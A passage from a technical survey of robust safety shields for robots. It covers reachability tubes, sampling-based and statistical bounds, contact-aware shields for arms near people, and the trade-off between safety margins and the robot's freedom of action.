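The argument has three requirements besides a correct uncertainty set:

- The first period needs a verified plan. A robot that starts at rest in a safe place has one, because it can stay there.
- The terminal set must be safe under disturbances. A hovering drone needs a controller that holds it in place against the wind. For robot arms, Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024), in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, use a complete stop, which industrial safety standards accept even if a person then touches the arm.
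- The computation must finish in time. Kochdumper, Krasowski and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection using Reachability Analysis*, allot a fixed time to it and start the tube from all states the robot could reach in that time. If the computation runs over, the shield treats the action as rejected.

The shield can reject an action that a precomputed robust safe set would allow, because it checks only one backup. For example, if an action would leave a car too close to an obstacle to stop, but the car could still swerve around it, a shield whose only backup is braking rejects the action.

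### How errors add up along the tube

Suppose each step adds an error of at most $W$ to the robot's speed. If nothing corrects the error, ten steps can add up to $10W$. A tracking controller compares the robot with the planned path and reduces the deviation at every step. If it leaves 80% of the old deviation each time, the deviation $e_k$ after $k$ steps follows

$$e_{k+1} = 0.8\,e_k + w_k, \quad |w_k| \le W, \qquad\text{so}\qquad |e_{10}| \le W\,(1 + 0.8 + \dots + 0.8^9) \approx 4.5\,W.$$

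The sum never exceeds $W/(1-0.8) = 5W$, however long the plan is.

| Steps | Largest error without correction | Largest error with tracking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $W$ | $W$ |
| 5 | $5W$ | $3.4W$ |
| 10 | $10W$ | $4.5W$ |
| 50 | $50W$ | $5W$ |

For the cart, an acceleration error of 1 m/s² gives a $W$ of 0.1 m/s per step. After ten steps, its predicted speed could be wrong by 1 m/s without tracking and by 0.45 m/s with it.

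Tracking uses part of the robot's control range. At the limit of $5W$, the controller must remove $W$ per step, which takes 1 m/s² of the cart's braking, so the planned path can use only 3 of the 4 m/s² available. Measurement error also adds to the deviation, because the controller corrects errors that are not there. If the speed measurement can be wrong by up to 0.02 m/s, the limit rises from 0.5 to 0.52 m/s.

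For a simulated car with large disturbances, Kochdumper and colleagues use the control law

$$u(t) = u_{\text{ref}}(t) + K\big(x(t) - x_{\text{ref}}(t)\big),$$

where $x_{\text{ref}}$ is the planned path, $u_{\text{ref}}$ the planned command and $K$ a fixed matrix. They compute the tube with this correction included and require the total command to stay within the car's limits.

### Propagating a zonotope

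For a linear model, a program multiplies the zonotope's center and generators by the model's matrix at each step, then shifts the center by the effect of the command and adds the disturbance's generators to the zonotope's list.

In the cart's first step, the acceleration error adds one generator, with entries of 0.1 m/s for speed and −5 mm for distance. In the second step, the extra speed brings the cart another 10 mm closer to the wall, so the generator's distance entry becomes −15 mm, and the program adds a new generator with a distance entry of −5 mm. After three steps, the distance entries are −25, −15 and −5 mm, so the distance can be wrong by up to 45 mm. The speed can be wrong by up to 0.3 m/s.

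Most robots are nonlinear, so the program uses a linear approximation and adds an allowance for its error. Suppose a robot drives at 1 m/s with a heading that could be off by 0.2 radians. The linear approximation takes the forward speed as 1 m/s, but the true forward speed could be up to 2% lower, so the program has to add 2 mm to the tube for each 0.1 s step. If the heading could be off by 0.4 radians, the allowance would be 8 mm. Larger sets therefore need larger allowances, which enlarge the sets further.

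The list of generators also grows. An arm with six independent joint disturbances adds six generators per step, or 600 over 100 steps. To keep the computation fast, programs use order reduction, which replaces many small generators with a few that enclose the original set. This discards information about which errors occur together. Suppose a disturbance turns one joint of a planar arm by up to 1° and the next joint by the same amount in the opposite direction, so the gripper keeps its orientation. If order reduction replaces this generator with a box, the two errors are treated as independent, and the computed set includes gripper orientations that are off by up to 2°.

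Each of these enlargements preserves the guarantee but makes the shield reject more actions.

### Tubes estimated from simulated runs

A program can also estimate a tube by sampling. Li and Bastani (2019), in *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics*, assume random disturbances with a known distribution. Their backup controller plans a nominal path to a resting point and tracks that path. To check a state, the shield simulates the backup controller many times and draws a box around the deviations at each time step. The state passes if the nominal path, widened by these boxes, stays safe and ends in the terminal set.

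Li and Bastani call a state $\epsilon$-robustly recoverable if the backup succeeds from it with a probability of at least $1-\epsilon$. The check can also be wrong because of unlucky samples, with a probability of $\delta$. For a single time step with $n$ state variables, they require $N$ simulated runs with

$$N \ge \frac{n \ln\frac{2eN}{n} + \ln\frac{4}{\delta}}{\epsilon^2}.$$

For a plan of $T$ steps, both probabilities grow by a factor of up to $T+1$.

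With four state variables and both probabilities at 1%, the formula requires about 605,000 runs. Li and Bastani used 1,500 in their experiments, for which the formula gives an $\epsilon$ of about 16% per time step. Over seven time steps, the total exceeds 100%, so the bound provides no guarantee. The formula also uses $n$ where the standard theory uses $2n$ to account for a box having two sides per dimension. Correcting this increases the number of runs required.

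The scenario formula used for fitted uncertainty sets gives a much tighter bound from the same samples. A four-dimensional box has eight fitted limits, so with 1,500 runs the formula gives 99% confidence that the chance of a new run leaving the box at a given time step is at most about 1.1%.

Even with enough samples, the guarantee does not cover an infinite run. Li and Bastani prove that from a recoverable state, the shield brings the robot to another recoverable state with high probability, but the risk at each step adds up. With an independent 0.1% risk in each step and ten steps per second, the robot would probably fail within two minutes. Li and Bastani note that no stronger guarantee is possible under their assumptions, since any step could bring a disturbance too large to handle. A worst-case tube avoids this problem if the disturbance is bounded, as it was in their tests.

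Those tests simulated a pole balancing on a cart and two kinds of moving particle. The robust shield kept all runs safe, while a shield that ignored the disturbance was only slightly safer than the learned policy alone. On the hardest task, a particle that steers like a car, the robust shield reduced the chance of reaching the goal by about 20%. To save time, Li and Bastani computed the boxes once, from a fixed starting state, and also estimated the terminal set by sampling. They acknowledge that these shortcuts break the guarantee. With 150 runs per task, the results are compatible with a failure rate of up to 2%.

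The shield also intervened more often when its backup was based on a linear model, because that backup could recover the pole from fewer states than the nonlinear one.

### A shield for robot arms near people

When a robot arm works beside a person, the person's possible movements often take up more space than the arm's error. Thumm and colleagues assume that no part of the body approaches the robot faster than 1.6 m/s. At that speed, a hand could move 48 cm if the arm needs 0.3 s to stop. The shield encloses every body part and robot link in capsules, which are cylinders with rounded ends, and computes where each capsule could be during each short interval of the plan. The person's capsules include the error and delay of the motion tracking, and the arm's include a bound on how far it can stray from its planned path. One way to obtain this bound is reachset-conformant identification, which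 Liu and colleagues carried out on the same type of arm.

An earlier version of the shield stopped the arm before the person could reach it. The new version, called SARA shield, also allows contact at low energy. For each interval, link and body part, one of these conditions must hold:

- The link and the body part cannot meet.
- They can meet, but the arm cannot clamp the person, and the link's kinetic energy is below the injury limit for free contact.
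- The arm could clamp the person, and the energy is below a lower limit for clamping.

To rule out clamping, the shield checks, for example, whether the gap between the link and the table is wider than the body part, or whether every point of the link is moving away from the table. For sharp tools, the energy limit is much lower for clamping than for free contact. When a tool's edge touches a hand, the limits are 0.02 J for clamping and 0.375 J for free contact. With an effective mass of 4.3 kg, these correspond to speeds of about 0.10 and 0.42 m/s.

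Thumm and colleagues tested the shield on a Schunk LWA 4P arm at 166.7 Hz while a person worked in the same space. The arm covered 93.7% of the path it would have covered without a shield, compared with 55.9% for the version that stops before any contact. They simulated the unshielded path because running the arm unshielded beside a person would have been dangerous.

In a separate test, they pressed four tool shapes against a force sensor that imitated five body parts, measuring each combination five times. No force exceeded its limit. They gave the shield the position of the imitation body part, so this test supports the energy calculation but not the tracking of people. The arm also struck a pendulum of varying mass, which never swung back with more than the permitted energy. A pendulum absorbs only part of the arm's energy unless the two masses match and the collision is elastic, so this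 test measured the energy the arm transferred rather than its total energy.

The proof assumes that people do not actively move into harmful contact. A person who swings a hand into the robot arm, even at less than 1.6 m/s, can add energy that is not included in the shield's calculation.

### Braking along the path of a learned policy

When a shield pushes an arm off its path, the policy may encounter situations that its training data did not contain. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) presents PACS, a filter that avoids this by braking only along the policy's planned path. PACS is for diffusion policies, which learn from demonstrations and generate a whole chunk of actions by gradually refining random noise. It turns each chunk into a smooth path through all its waypoints and then runs the procedure above at 1 kHz, with a stop along the path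 as the backup. The policy's inputs include camera images and joint angles but not speeds, so slowing the arm does not make them unfamiliar.

The table shows success rates in simulation, with 100 runs per task and a moving obstacle on the tabletop. In both PACS rows, the robot may make contact at low energy.

| Method | Lift a block | Move a can | Fit a square nut | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
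| No shield | 100% | 99% | 74% | 91% |
| Control barrier function | 11% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| PACS, one action at a time | 94% | 33% | 4% | 44% |
| PACS, whole chunk | 93% | 85% | 38% | 72% |

PACS still lost 19 percentage points compared with the unshielded policy. Another unshielded configuration, apparently the PACS path planner with its safety check off, averaged 70%. If so, the path planner caused most of the loss and the shield caused little of it.

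In hardware tests, a robot arm sorted blocks beside a person, took blocks from a moving hand and fed a person with a fork. Römer and colleagues report 37% better task success than with reactive filters, which steer the arm away from obstacles. This figure measures task completion, so the safety claim depends on the proof, which again assumes bounds on tracking error, measurement error and the speed of moving objects.

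Checking a predicted motion without a disturbance set gives a weaker guarantee. Vats, Xia and Figueroa (2026), in *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies*, simulate a learned motion once, without disturbances, and take its smallest clearance from obstacles as its safety value. They tested the method on a Franka arm and proved that the states with a nonnegative value form the largest set in which the nominal motion stays safe. But a path that just touches an obstacle has a value of zero and counts as safe, so any tracking error toward the obstacle would cause a collision. Engineers therefore have to enlarge the obstacles by a bound on the tracking error, and the certificate does not provide that bound.

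### Finding the closest safe command

The procedure so far accepts or rejects an action. Kochdumper and colleagues instead compute a reachable set for all possible commands at once and look for the safe command closest to the proposed one. To do this, they need a set that records which command leads to which states. They use a polynomial zonotope,

$$\mathcal{PZ} = \Big\{\, c + \sum_{i=1}^{h} \Big(\prod_{k=1}^{p} \alpha_k^{E_{ki}}\Big) g_i + \sum_{j=1}^{q} \beta_j\, \tilde g_j \;:\; \alpha_k, \beta_j \in [-1,1] \,\Big\}.$$

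The factors $\alpha_k$ represent the command, and the factors $\beta_j$ represent disturbances and approximation errors. The exponents $E_{ki}$ allow curved sets. The shield can choose $\alpha$, but the result must be safe for every $\beta$. The program therefore enlarges each obstacle by the $\beta$ terms, which leaves polynomial conditions on $\alpha$ alone.

The cart's commands run from −4 to 2 m/s², so they can be written as $u = -1 + 3\alpha$. After one period with the worst disturbance, the cart has $0.45 - 0.015\alpha$ metres left and a speed of $1.5 + 0.3\alpha$ m/s. It can still stop at 3 m/s² if

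$$0.165\,\alpha + 0.015\,\alpha^2 \le 0.075,$$

which holds for $\alpha$ up to about 0.44. The policy's proposal of 2 m/s² corresponds to $\alpha = 1$, and the closest safe command is about 0.3 m/s².

With several obstacles, the set of safe commands can have a complicated shape, because the robot may pass an obstacle on either side. The program then has to solve an optimization problem that includes yes-or-no choices, which can take a long time. Kochdumper and colleagues speed it up by simplifying the curved conditions and computing some reachable sets in advance, but this excludes some safe commands. The method is also conservative because the approximation error has to cover all commands at once, although the robot will use only one.

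The shield was tested on an F1tenth, a racing car half a metre long, with disturbance and measurement bounds fitted to recorded drives. The prediction horizon was 2 s, and solving the optimization took 0.14 s on average. In the reported test, the learned policy drove the car into an obstacle without the shield and reached the goal with it. In 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, the shield reduced collisions from 10 to 0, and the share of runs that reached the goal rose from 95.35% to 96.25%.

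The basic version guarantees safety only until the end of the lookahead, because it does not require a terminal set. Kochdumper and colleagues suggest adding a separate fail-safe planner or requiring every plan to end in a stop.

### Inflating a tube for a controller that uses images

Computing a tube for a tracking controller requires a formula for its commands. If the controller is a neural network that reads camera images, its commands depend on thousands of pixels, and existing programs cannot propagate sets through it. Geng, Baldauf and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging Dimensions*, train small networks to imitate such a controller using only the robot's state, such as position and speed. They compute tubes for the small networks and then enlarge them to cover the difference between the two controllers. They do this in one of two ways:

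- Trajectory-based inflation runs both controllers from the same starting state and records the largest distance between their paths. It adds a bound on this distance to every set in the tube.
- Action-based inflation records the largest difference between their commands. It adds a bound on this difference to the small network's output at every step, before computing the next set.

The bounds come from conformal prediction, a statistical method that needs no assumption about how the differences are distributed. For each region of starting states, Geng and colleagues simulate 60 runs and sort the recorded differences. To cover a new run with 95% probability, they use the value with rank $\lceil 61 \times 0.95 \rceil = 58$, the third largest. A finite bound at this probability requires at least 19 runs.

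The tests covered an inverted pendulum, a car climbing a hill and a pole on a cart, all in simulation. With several small networks per task, trajectory-based inflation verified 79%, 72% and 75% of the truly safe starting regions, respectively. Action-based inflation verified 41%, 27% and 72%. It assumes that the largest command difference could occur at every step and in the worst direction, whereas trajectory-based inflation uses recorded paths, in which some differences partly cancel. In every case, at least 97.9% of the regions verified were truly safe.

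The 95% applies to one run from a randomly drawn starting state. Geng and colleagues state a stronger theorem, that the inflated tube contains the paths from all starting states with a probability of at least 95%, but conformal prediction does not support this. Suppose the two controllers stay within 1 cm of each other from 98% of the starting states and drift 1 m apart from the other 2%. The third-largest difference in 60 runs is then 1 cm or less in 88% of cases. The tube therefore usually misses the paths from that 2%, although it still contains the path from a random start with a probability of more than 95%.

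The 95% is also an average over possible sets of 60 runs. For a given region, the bound has about a 5% chance of covering less than 90% of starts, so this would happen in about three of the 64 regions used for the pendulum.

Geng and colleagues verified their controllers before operation, which took about six hours of computation per task. A shield could store the resulting bounds and add them to its tubes while the robot runs, but the statistical guarantee would no longer apply directly, because it requires independent starting states from a fixed distribution and a shield starts each check wherever the previous action left the robot. The shield also uses the backup mostly in states close to danger, which may be rare among the 60 random starts.

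## How much freedom of action the margin costs

A larger margin protects the robot against larger errors but allows it fewer states and actions. Engineers can calculate this loss of freedom before deployment from the model, the uncertainty set and the task. If a shield is too restrictive, they also need to know why, because the cause determines whether to collect data, refine a grid or fit better brakes.

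### Measuring permissiveness

Three quantities are useful:

- The share of states kept is the size of the robust safe set divided by the size of the region in which the robot operates.
- The share of actions allowed is the fraction of commands that the shield passes, either in one state or averaged over many.
- The best return is the highest reward that any policy can earn under the shield. For a robot that only has to reach a goal, it can be the shortest possible travel time.

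No correct shield can keep more states than the largest robust safe set, $\Omega^*$, but even a shield that keeps nearly all states can make the task impossible. Suppose a doorway 1.2 m wide connects two 10 m by 10 m rooms, and a round robot is 1 m across. Increasing the margin around the walls from 9 to 11 cm removes less than 1% of the robot's possible positions, but the robot can no longer pass through the doorway. If its task is to deliver parcels to the other room, its best return falls to zero.

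The share of actions a shield allows depends on the policy that proposes them. Heck and colleagues tested a shield that tolerates no risk with three policies on a simulated delivery drone. The shield allowed 20.7% of actions from a policy that pursued reward and ignored safety, 55.4% from a cautious policy, and 72.2% from a random one. Testing the shield only with random actions would therefore underestimate how often it interferes with a trained policy.

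The average share of actions allowed per kept state can fall even when the shield allows everything it did before and more. This can happen with a finer grid, which often adds states at the edge of the safe set where only full braking is allowed. Including excluded states in the average, with zero allowed actions each, avoids this problem.

Because some blocked actions matter more than others, *Measuring Permissiveness in Parity Games* (2011) assigns a penalty to each one and looks for the winning strategy with the lowest penalty. A low penalty does not ensure good task performance, so *Multi-weighted Reachability Games and Their Application to Permissiveness* (2023) tracks penalty and task cost separately. In its example, the lowest possible penalty is 2, and no strategy with that penalty can guarantee a task cost below 16.

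Corsi and colleagues call a shield minimally intervening if it intervenes only when some modelled disturbance could otherwise push the robot out of the states the shield can protect. If the disturbance bound is far too large, such a shield can still interrupt the real robot constantly for no benefit.

### The cart as the error bound grows

The cart brakes at 4 m/s², and its acceleration error is at most $W$. In the worst case it slows at only $4-W$, so from speed $v$ it needs a distance of

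$$\frac{v^2}{2(4-W)}.$$

States with a distance of 0 to 2 m from the wall and a speed of 0 to 2 m/s form a rectangle. For $W$ up to 3 m/s², the cart is not guaranteed to stop before the wall from a fraction $1/(3(4-W))$ of the rectangle's area. The table also gives the share of commands between −4 and 2 m/s² that the shield allows when the cart is 0.6 m from the wall and moving at 1.5 m/s. The last column gives the shortest time in which a cart starting at rest 1.5 m from the wall can drive up to it and stop. These times assume a level floor, no actual error and a very short control period.

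| Error bound $W$ | Distance needed from 2 m/s | Share of states excluded | Commands allowed at 0.6 m, 1.5 m/s | Shortest time over 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 m | 8.3% | 100% | 1.50 s |
| 1 m/s² | 0.67 m | 11.1% | 72% | 1.58 s |
| 2 m/s² | 1.00 m | 16.7% | 9% | 1.73 s |
| 3 m/s² | 2.00 m | 33.3% | none | 2.12 s |
| 4 m/s² | no distance is enough | every moving state | none | never arrives |

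Even a perfectly modelled cart cannot stop from the 8.3% of states in the first row, so their exclusion is not due to the margin. A bound of 1 m/s² excludes another 2.8 percentage points, and a bound of 3 m/s² another 25.

The stopping distance rises slowly at first, then steeply as the error bound approaches the braking power. Raising the bound from 0 to 0.1 m/s² adds 1.3 cm to the stopping distance from 2 m/s, while raising it from 3 to 3.1 m/s² adds 22 cm. A generous safety factor therefore adds little distance for a robot with strong brakes and small errors, but even a small reduction in the bound is worth some effort if the robot needs most of its braking power to overcome the error.

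Raising the bound from 1 to 2 m/s² shrinks the safe set by less than 6% of the rectangle and makes the trip 10% longer, but the share of commands allowed in the state at 0.6 m and 1.5 m/s falls from 72% to 9%. A policy that often visits such states would be restricted far more than the changes in safe set and trip time suggest.

### Finding the source of the conservatism

A shield may exclude a state for four different reasons, each with its own test and remedy.

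| Source | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The robot's error really is that large | Errors in fresh tests come close to the bound | Improve the low-level control or the nominal model |
| The bound is larger than the error | Errors in fresh tests stay far below the bound, everywhere or in some regions | Refit with more tests, or let the bound vary by state |
| Coarse cells or loose tubes | The safe set grows when engineers refine the computation and leave the uncertainty set unchanged | Use smaller cells, shorter time steps or less order reduction |
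| The adversary may change an error that is in fact constant | Tubes computed for fixed values of the error are together much smaller than the tube for a changing error | Model the error as constant, or estimate it during operation |

The sources of the margin can differ greatly in size. Suppose the cart's real error never exceeds 0.6 m/s², but its shield uses a bound of 1 m/s² and a grid with 10 cm cells. From 1.5 m/s, a cart without error needs 28 cm to stop. The real error adds 5 cm, and the overestimate in the bound adds 4 cm. In the earlier grid calculation, rounding added another 24 cm. Switching to smaller cells would take an afternoon and remove most of that 24 cm, while a month of measurements could remove at most the 4 cm due to the overestimate.

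Engineers should therefore refine the computation first, because this requires no robot and does not weaken the guarantee. If a finer grid no longer enlarges the safe set, the remaining loss of freedom comes from the uncertainty set. A learned value function has no grid to refine, but engineers can start from an excluded state and search for a disturbance within the bound that defeats the backup policy. If they find one, the backup policy cannot guarantee safety from that state, although a better policy might. If a thorough search finds none, the network may be too cautious there.

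Reducing a loose bound is riskier, because new tests support the smaller bound only in the conditions they covered. A single bound also has to cover the worst disturbance anywhere the robot goes. *From Space to Time* (2025) points out that a shield whose bound is constant over space and time would not preserve safety where disturbances vary by location. If engineers set the bound for the windiest corner of a yard, the shield is safe everywhere but too cautious outside that corner.

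### Errors that are constant and errors that are brief

Most robust shields let the disturbance take any value within its bound at every step. This doesn't reduce the cart's freedom of action, because a constant push towards the wall is already the worst case, but it does restrict other maneuvers. Suppose a steering bias turns a robot's heading by a constant 0.05 radians. If the robot drives 1 m forwards and then 1 m backwards, it returns to where it started. But a shield that lets the bias reverse between the two movements must allow for the robot ending up 10 cm to one side.

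*Sampling-based Reachability Analysis* (2020) notes that many methods for propagating uncertainty ignore this link between time steps, which can make their reachable sets too large. One remedy is to treat the unknown constant as an extra state that never changes, as *Peak Estimation for Uncertain and Switched Systems* (2021) does. *Reachability Analysis for Linear Systems with Uncertain Parameters using Polynomial Zonotopes* (2024) tracks constant parameters throughout the tube and has a separate extension for parameters that vary.

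The additional state works well for a tube around a fixed backup controller. In a game it needs care, because the computed strategy may depend on the steering bias, which the robot does not measure. The resulting safe set would then be too large.

Learning a constant while the robot runs can help much more than a tighter tube. Ho (2026), in *Consistent Model Chasing Is Minimax Optimal*, calculates the exact benefit for a simple system,

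$$x_{t+1} = a\,x_t + u_t + w_t, \qquad |w_t| \le 1, \quad |a| \le \Delta,$$

where $x$ could be a robot's deviation from its path, which starts at zero. The controller does not know $a$. If $a$ is constant, the best controller keeps the deviation within $1+\Delta$, however large $\Delta$ is. If $a$ can change at every step, no controller can guarantee any limit once $\Delta$ reaches 1. Even below that threshold the difference is large. With $\Delta = 0.9$, the guaranteed limit is 1.9 for a constant $a$, but Ho's argument for the changing case gives 10.

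Ho's controller records which values of $a$ are consistent with the data and cancels the effect of the middle one. Suppose $\Delta = 3$ and the first push moves the robot to $x = 1$. This gives no information about $a$, so the middle value is still 0 and the controller does nothing. In the worst case $a$ is 3, which together with another push raises the deviation to 4. Only $a = 3$ could have produced a deviation that large, so the controller can now cancel the effect of $a$ exactly and bring the deviation back to at most 1.

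The result assumes one state variable, exact measurements and unlimited commands, so it does not directly provide a shield for a robot with limited brakes. The robot also needs enough room for the one large deviation that reveals $a$.

The opposite mismatch occurs when disturbances are strong but brief. A bound on their size lets the adversary push at full strength forever. So, Yu and Fan (2026), in *LEAP-CBF*, instead limit the total effort of the disturbance over the run. Their safety value is the least effort that would make the robot fail under a given backup policy:

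$$J(x_0) = \inf_{d} \int_0^{T} \ell(d_t)\, dt,$$

where $T$ is the time of failure and $\ell$ measures effort, for example the size of the push. If $J$ is at least $D$ at the start, a filter that switches to the backup policy whenever $J$ falls to $D$ keeps the robot safe against every disturbance with a total effort below $D$.

Suppose bumps in the floor can accelerate the cart at up to 3 m/s² but add no more than 0.15 m/s to its speed in total. If we use only the 3 m/s² limit, we calculate that the cart needs 2 m to stop from 2 m/s. Using the 0.15 m/s limit reduces that distance to less than 0.58 m.

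So and colleagues simulated a system like the cart and tested filters that assume a bound on the size of the push, using progressively larger bounds. Larger bounds made the runs safer but required more intervention. The effort-based filter was as safe as the safest of these filters and intervened less. The proof applies to the exact $J$, but for complex robots So and colleagues estimate $J$ with a neural network. The effort limit also covers the entire run, so a floor that slopes enough to accelerate the cart at only 0.1 m/s² would use up the 0.15 m/s limit in 1.5 seconds. Persistent errors therefore still need a bound on their size.

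### A narrow gap that a fixed margin closes

*Confidence-Adaptive Lipschitz-Managed Control Barrier Functions for Risk-Aware Control* (van Dolderen, 2025), a master's thesis at TU Delft, simulates a case close to the doorway example. The robot knows its position only approximately, and beacons make the estimate accurate in some places and poor in others. The robot is a square with 1 m sides, and the filter allows for its full diagonal of 1.41 m. The robot has to pass through six openings between 1.75 and 2.50 m wide.

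The filter tightens its barrier condition by a margin of the form

$$M = \varepsilon\,\big(L_1 + L_2 \|u\|\big),$$

where $\varepsilon$ bounds the position error and $u$ is the commanded velocity. The numbers $L_1$ and $L_2$ limit how quickly the terms of the barrier condition change with position. The margin can therefore shrink because the robot knows its position better, because the condition is less sensitive nearby, or because the robot drives more slowly.

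Van Dolderen compared three versions in two environments, with three runs each. Clearance is the free space the filter required beyond the robot's diagonal.

| Version | Clearance in the gap world | Clearance among scattered obstacles | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One error bound and one sensitivity bound everywhere | 0.97 m | 1.08 m | No |
| Error bound depends on location | 0.45 m | 0.41 m | No |
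| CALM-CBF: both bounds depend on location, with adjustable risk | 0.34 m | 0.34 m | Yes |

Making the error bound depend on location more than halved the required clearance without losing the worst-case guarantee, provided the local bound is correct. But the robot still got stuck. Only the full version passed through the narrowest opening, which is 34 cm wider than the robot's diagonal.

The full version gave up part of the guarantee to do so. It estimates the local sensitivity from sampled points and can ignore the steepest slopes. When the robot makes too little progress near an obstacle, a supervisor lowers both the speed limit and the percentile of slopes that the filter accounts for. In a typical run in the gap world, this percentile averaged about 93. The worst-case proof requires 100, and even the steepest sampled slope can be less steep than the true maximum.

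No collisions occurred, but the study included only a few simulated runs with fixed obstacles. The error bound is also statistical. It is set at three standard deviations of the noise, which van Dolderen takes to cover 99.7% of estimates. At 50 independent estimates per second, an error would exceed the bound about every seven seconds.

A further test raised the maximum noise from 0.10 m to 0.15 m and then 0.20 m. The required clearance grew from 0.34 m to 0.51 m and then 0.65 m, and the robot reached the goal only at 0.10 m of noise. At 0.15 m, adjusting the margin was no longer enough, so a robot with that much noise would need better positioning or a wider gap.

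### A permitted risk on a walking humanoid

In *SHIELD*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) accept some risk from the outset. Their filter adjusts velocity commands before they reach the walking controller of a Unitree G1, a humanoid 1.32 m tall. The nominal model assumes that the robot moves exactly as commanded. A neural network trained on about six minutes of recorded walking predicts the distribution of this model's error from the last four states and commands.

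The filter uses the average predicted error to correct the command and the spread to keep the robot safe. The safety value $h$ must satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}\big[h(x_{k+1})\big] \ge \alpha\, h(x_k),$$

so the value may fall on average by at most a fraction $1-\alpha$ per step. Engineers choose the permitted risk $P$ of leaving the safe set within $K$ steps, and a program finds the $\alpha$ that achieves it. The calculation requires that $h$ never comes out more than $\delta$ below its expected value in one step and that its variance stays below $\sigma^2$. With $m = \alpha^K h(x_0)/\delta$ and $s = K\sigma^2/\delta^2$, the bound on the risk is

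$$P \le e^{m}\Big(\frac{s}{m+s}\Big)^{m+s}.$$

Suppose $K = 10$, $s = 1$ and the robot starts with a safety value of $5\delta$. With $\alpha = 0.95$, the value may fall on average to 60% of its starting level over the ten steps, and the risk is at most 8%. Lowering this bound to 1.5% requires an $\alpha$ of 0.98, which lets the value fall on average only to 82%. If the robot starts closer to danger, at $2\delta$, the bound stays above 27% for every $\alpha$ below 1.

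In the hardware tests, the robot walked past fixed obstacles. With a filter that lacked the learned error, the robot either collided or, at an overly cautious setting, took almost twice as long to reach the goal. *Towards Dynamical Safety on Humanoids with Stochastic Controllers with SHIELD*, a workshop version of the work, gives this setting as $\alpha = 0.99$. With the learned error, the robot passed the obstacles without contact. The comparison is mainly qualitative, and the new filter both corrects the average error and allows for its spread, so the tests do not show how much of the improvement came from accepting a risk.

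In simulation, a higher permitted risk let the robot travel farther but caused more violations. The violation rate stayed well below the target, but Yang and colleagues measured the share of time steps spent in violation, whereas the target limits the chance of any violation within ten steps. If one step in a ten-step window is a violation, the first measure gives 10%, while the second counts the whole window as a failure. The comparison may therefore make the filter look safer than it is.

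The guarantee also weakens over time, because Yang and colleagues recalculate $\alpha$ for each window and add the risks. The robot updates the error estimate 0.83 times per second. If each update starts a new window, a risk of 1% per window adds up to as much as 50% after one minute. The variance comes from the six minutes of data, and the proof covers only one obstacle. The method still needs a hard bound, $\delta$, which Yang and colleagues derive from the length of the robot's steps.

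### Worst-case or probabilistic bounds

The main argument for worst-case bounds is that their guarantee does not weaken over time, provided the error stays within its bound. The bound also covers persistent errors such as a sloping floor, which a probabilistic shield handles correctly only if it models how successive errors are related. For risks as low as one collision in a million hours, engineers can't collect enough data to estimate the probability directly.

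A larger worst-case set can also help the robot recover from unexpected states. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) adds an artificial disturbance to the model so that the filter can steer the robot back after it leaves the safe set. The added disturbance makes the certified set smaller and the filter more restrictive during normal operation.

Supporters of probabilistic bounds can reply that the error may also exceed a worst-case bound fitted to measurements, and that the shield's proof does not account for this. Some errors have no useful maximum. If the bound covers even the rarest position error, the shield may keep the robot from going through any doorway, and people may then switch the shield off.

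How much freedom a policy gains from a permitted risk depends on the task. The table shows the share of choices that Heck and colleagues' shields allowed a reward-seeking policy in three simulated models. These shields use the exact transition probabilities and guarantee that total risk stays within the stated limit.

| Model | No risk | 5% risk | 20% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor with a pit | 2.0% | 2.0% | 96.8% |
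| Delivery drone | 20.7% | 25.9% | 65.6% |
| Power management | 77.1% | 84.8% | 90.8% |

In the corridor, accepting a 5% risk does not raise the share at all, and accepting a 10% risk raises it only to 20.2%. For the drone, most of the gain comes between 5% and 20%, which is far more risk than most operators would accept. These models are small and none is a physical robot, but they show that accepting a little risk does not always increase freedom of action.

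A strict shield can also lose its guarantee in states where no action is safe enough. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) calls these states stuck, and its proof assumes none exist. Engineers should check for stuck states whenever they enlarge a margin.

Hard and probabilistic bounds can be combined. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) assumes that unexpected measurements have the worst effect possible within a bound, and enlarges the unsafe region according to the current uncertainty about the robot's position. The certified states are then safe with a chosen probability. It makes sense to use hard bounds for persistent errors, such as slope, payload and delay, and probabilistic bounds for fast noise that engineers can measure thousands of times.

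### Choosing the margin

Engineers can choose the margin as follows:

1. Fit the uncertainty set to measurements and check it with fresh tests.
2. State the task as a condition a program can check, such as a route, a minimum speed or a deadline.
3. Multiply all bounds by a common factor, starting at zero, and compute a shield for each value. Record the states kept, the actions allowed, the best return and any stuck states.
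4. Find the largest factor at which the task is still feasible.
5. Repeat the sweep for each bound separately to see which one limits the task.

If the cart has to cover the 1.5 m to the wall within 1.7 s, the task is feasible for bounds of up to 1.84 m/s². A fitted bound of 1 m/s² therefore leaves room for a safety factor. Raising the bound to 1.5 m/s² protects against errors up to 50% larger than the fitted bound and increases the shortest time only from 1.58 to 1.64 s.

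If the fitted bound is 2.2 m/s², the shortest time is 1.78 s and the task is infeasible. Once engineers have ruled out coarse cells and an adversary that is too strong, three options remain:

- Collecting data helps if the bound is loose. If all errors above 1.8 m/s² occurred on one ramp, for example, further tests could support a lower bound for the rest of the floor.
- Improving control helps if the error is real. Brakes that deliver 4.4 instead of 4 m/s² would reduce the time to 1.69 s, and so would a motor controller that compensates for part of the slope.
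- Restricting operation is the remaining choice. The operator can keep the cart off the ramp or extend the deadline to 1.8 s.

Lowering the bound to 1.84 m/s² without new evidence would also give the desired result, but the cart's guarantee would not cover the floors where engineers had measured larger errors.

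## Changing the disturbance bound during operation

A fixed disturbance bound can be too large in most places and too small in a few. Suppose the cart's acceleration error is at most 0.3 m/s² on most of a warehouse floor, 1 m/s² on one ramp and 2 m/s² on a patch of leaked oil. With a fixed bound of 1 m/s², the shield keeps the cart needlessly far from walls on the level floor but can let it crash on the oil. A bound of 2 m/s² would cover the oil, but engineers may not know about the leak. The robot can instead measure its model error while it drives and adjust the bound.

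### The update loop

Most adaptive shields repeat four steps:

1. Predict the next state with the nominal model.
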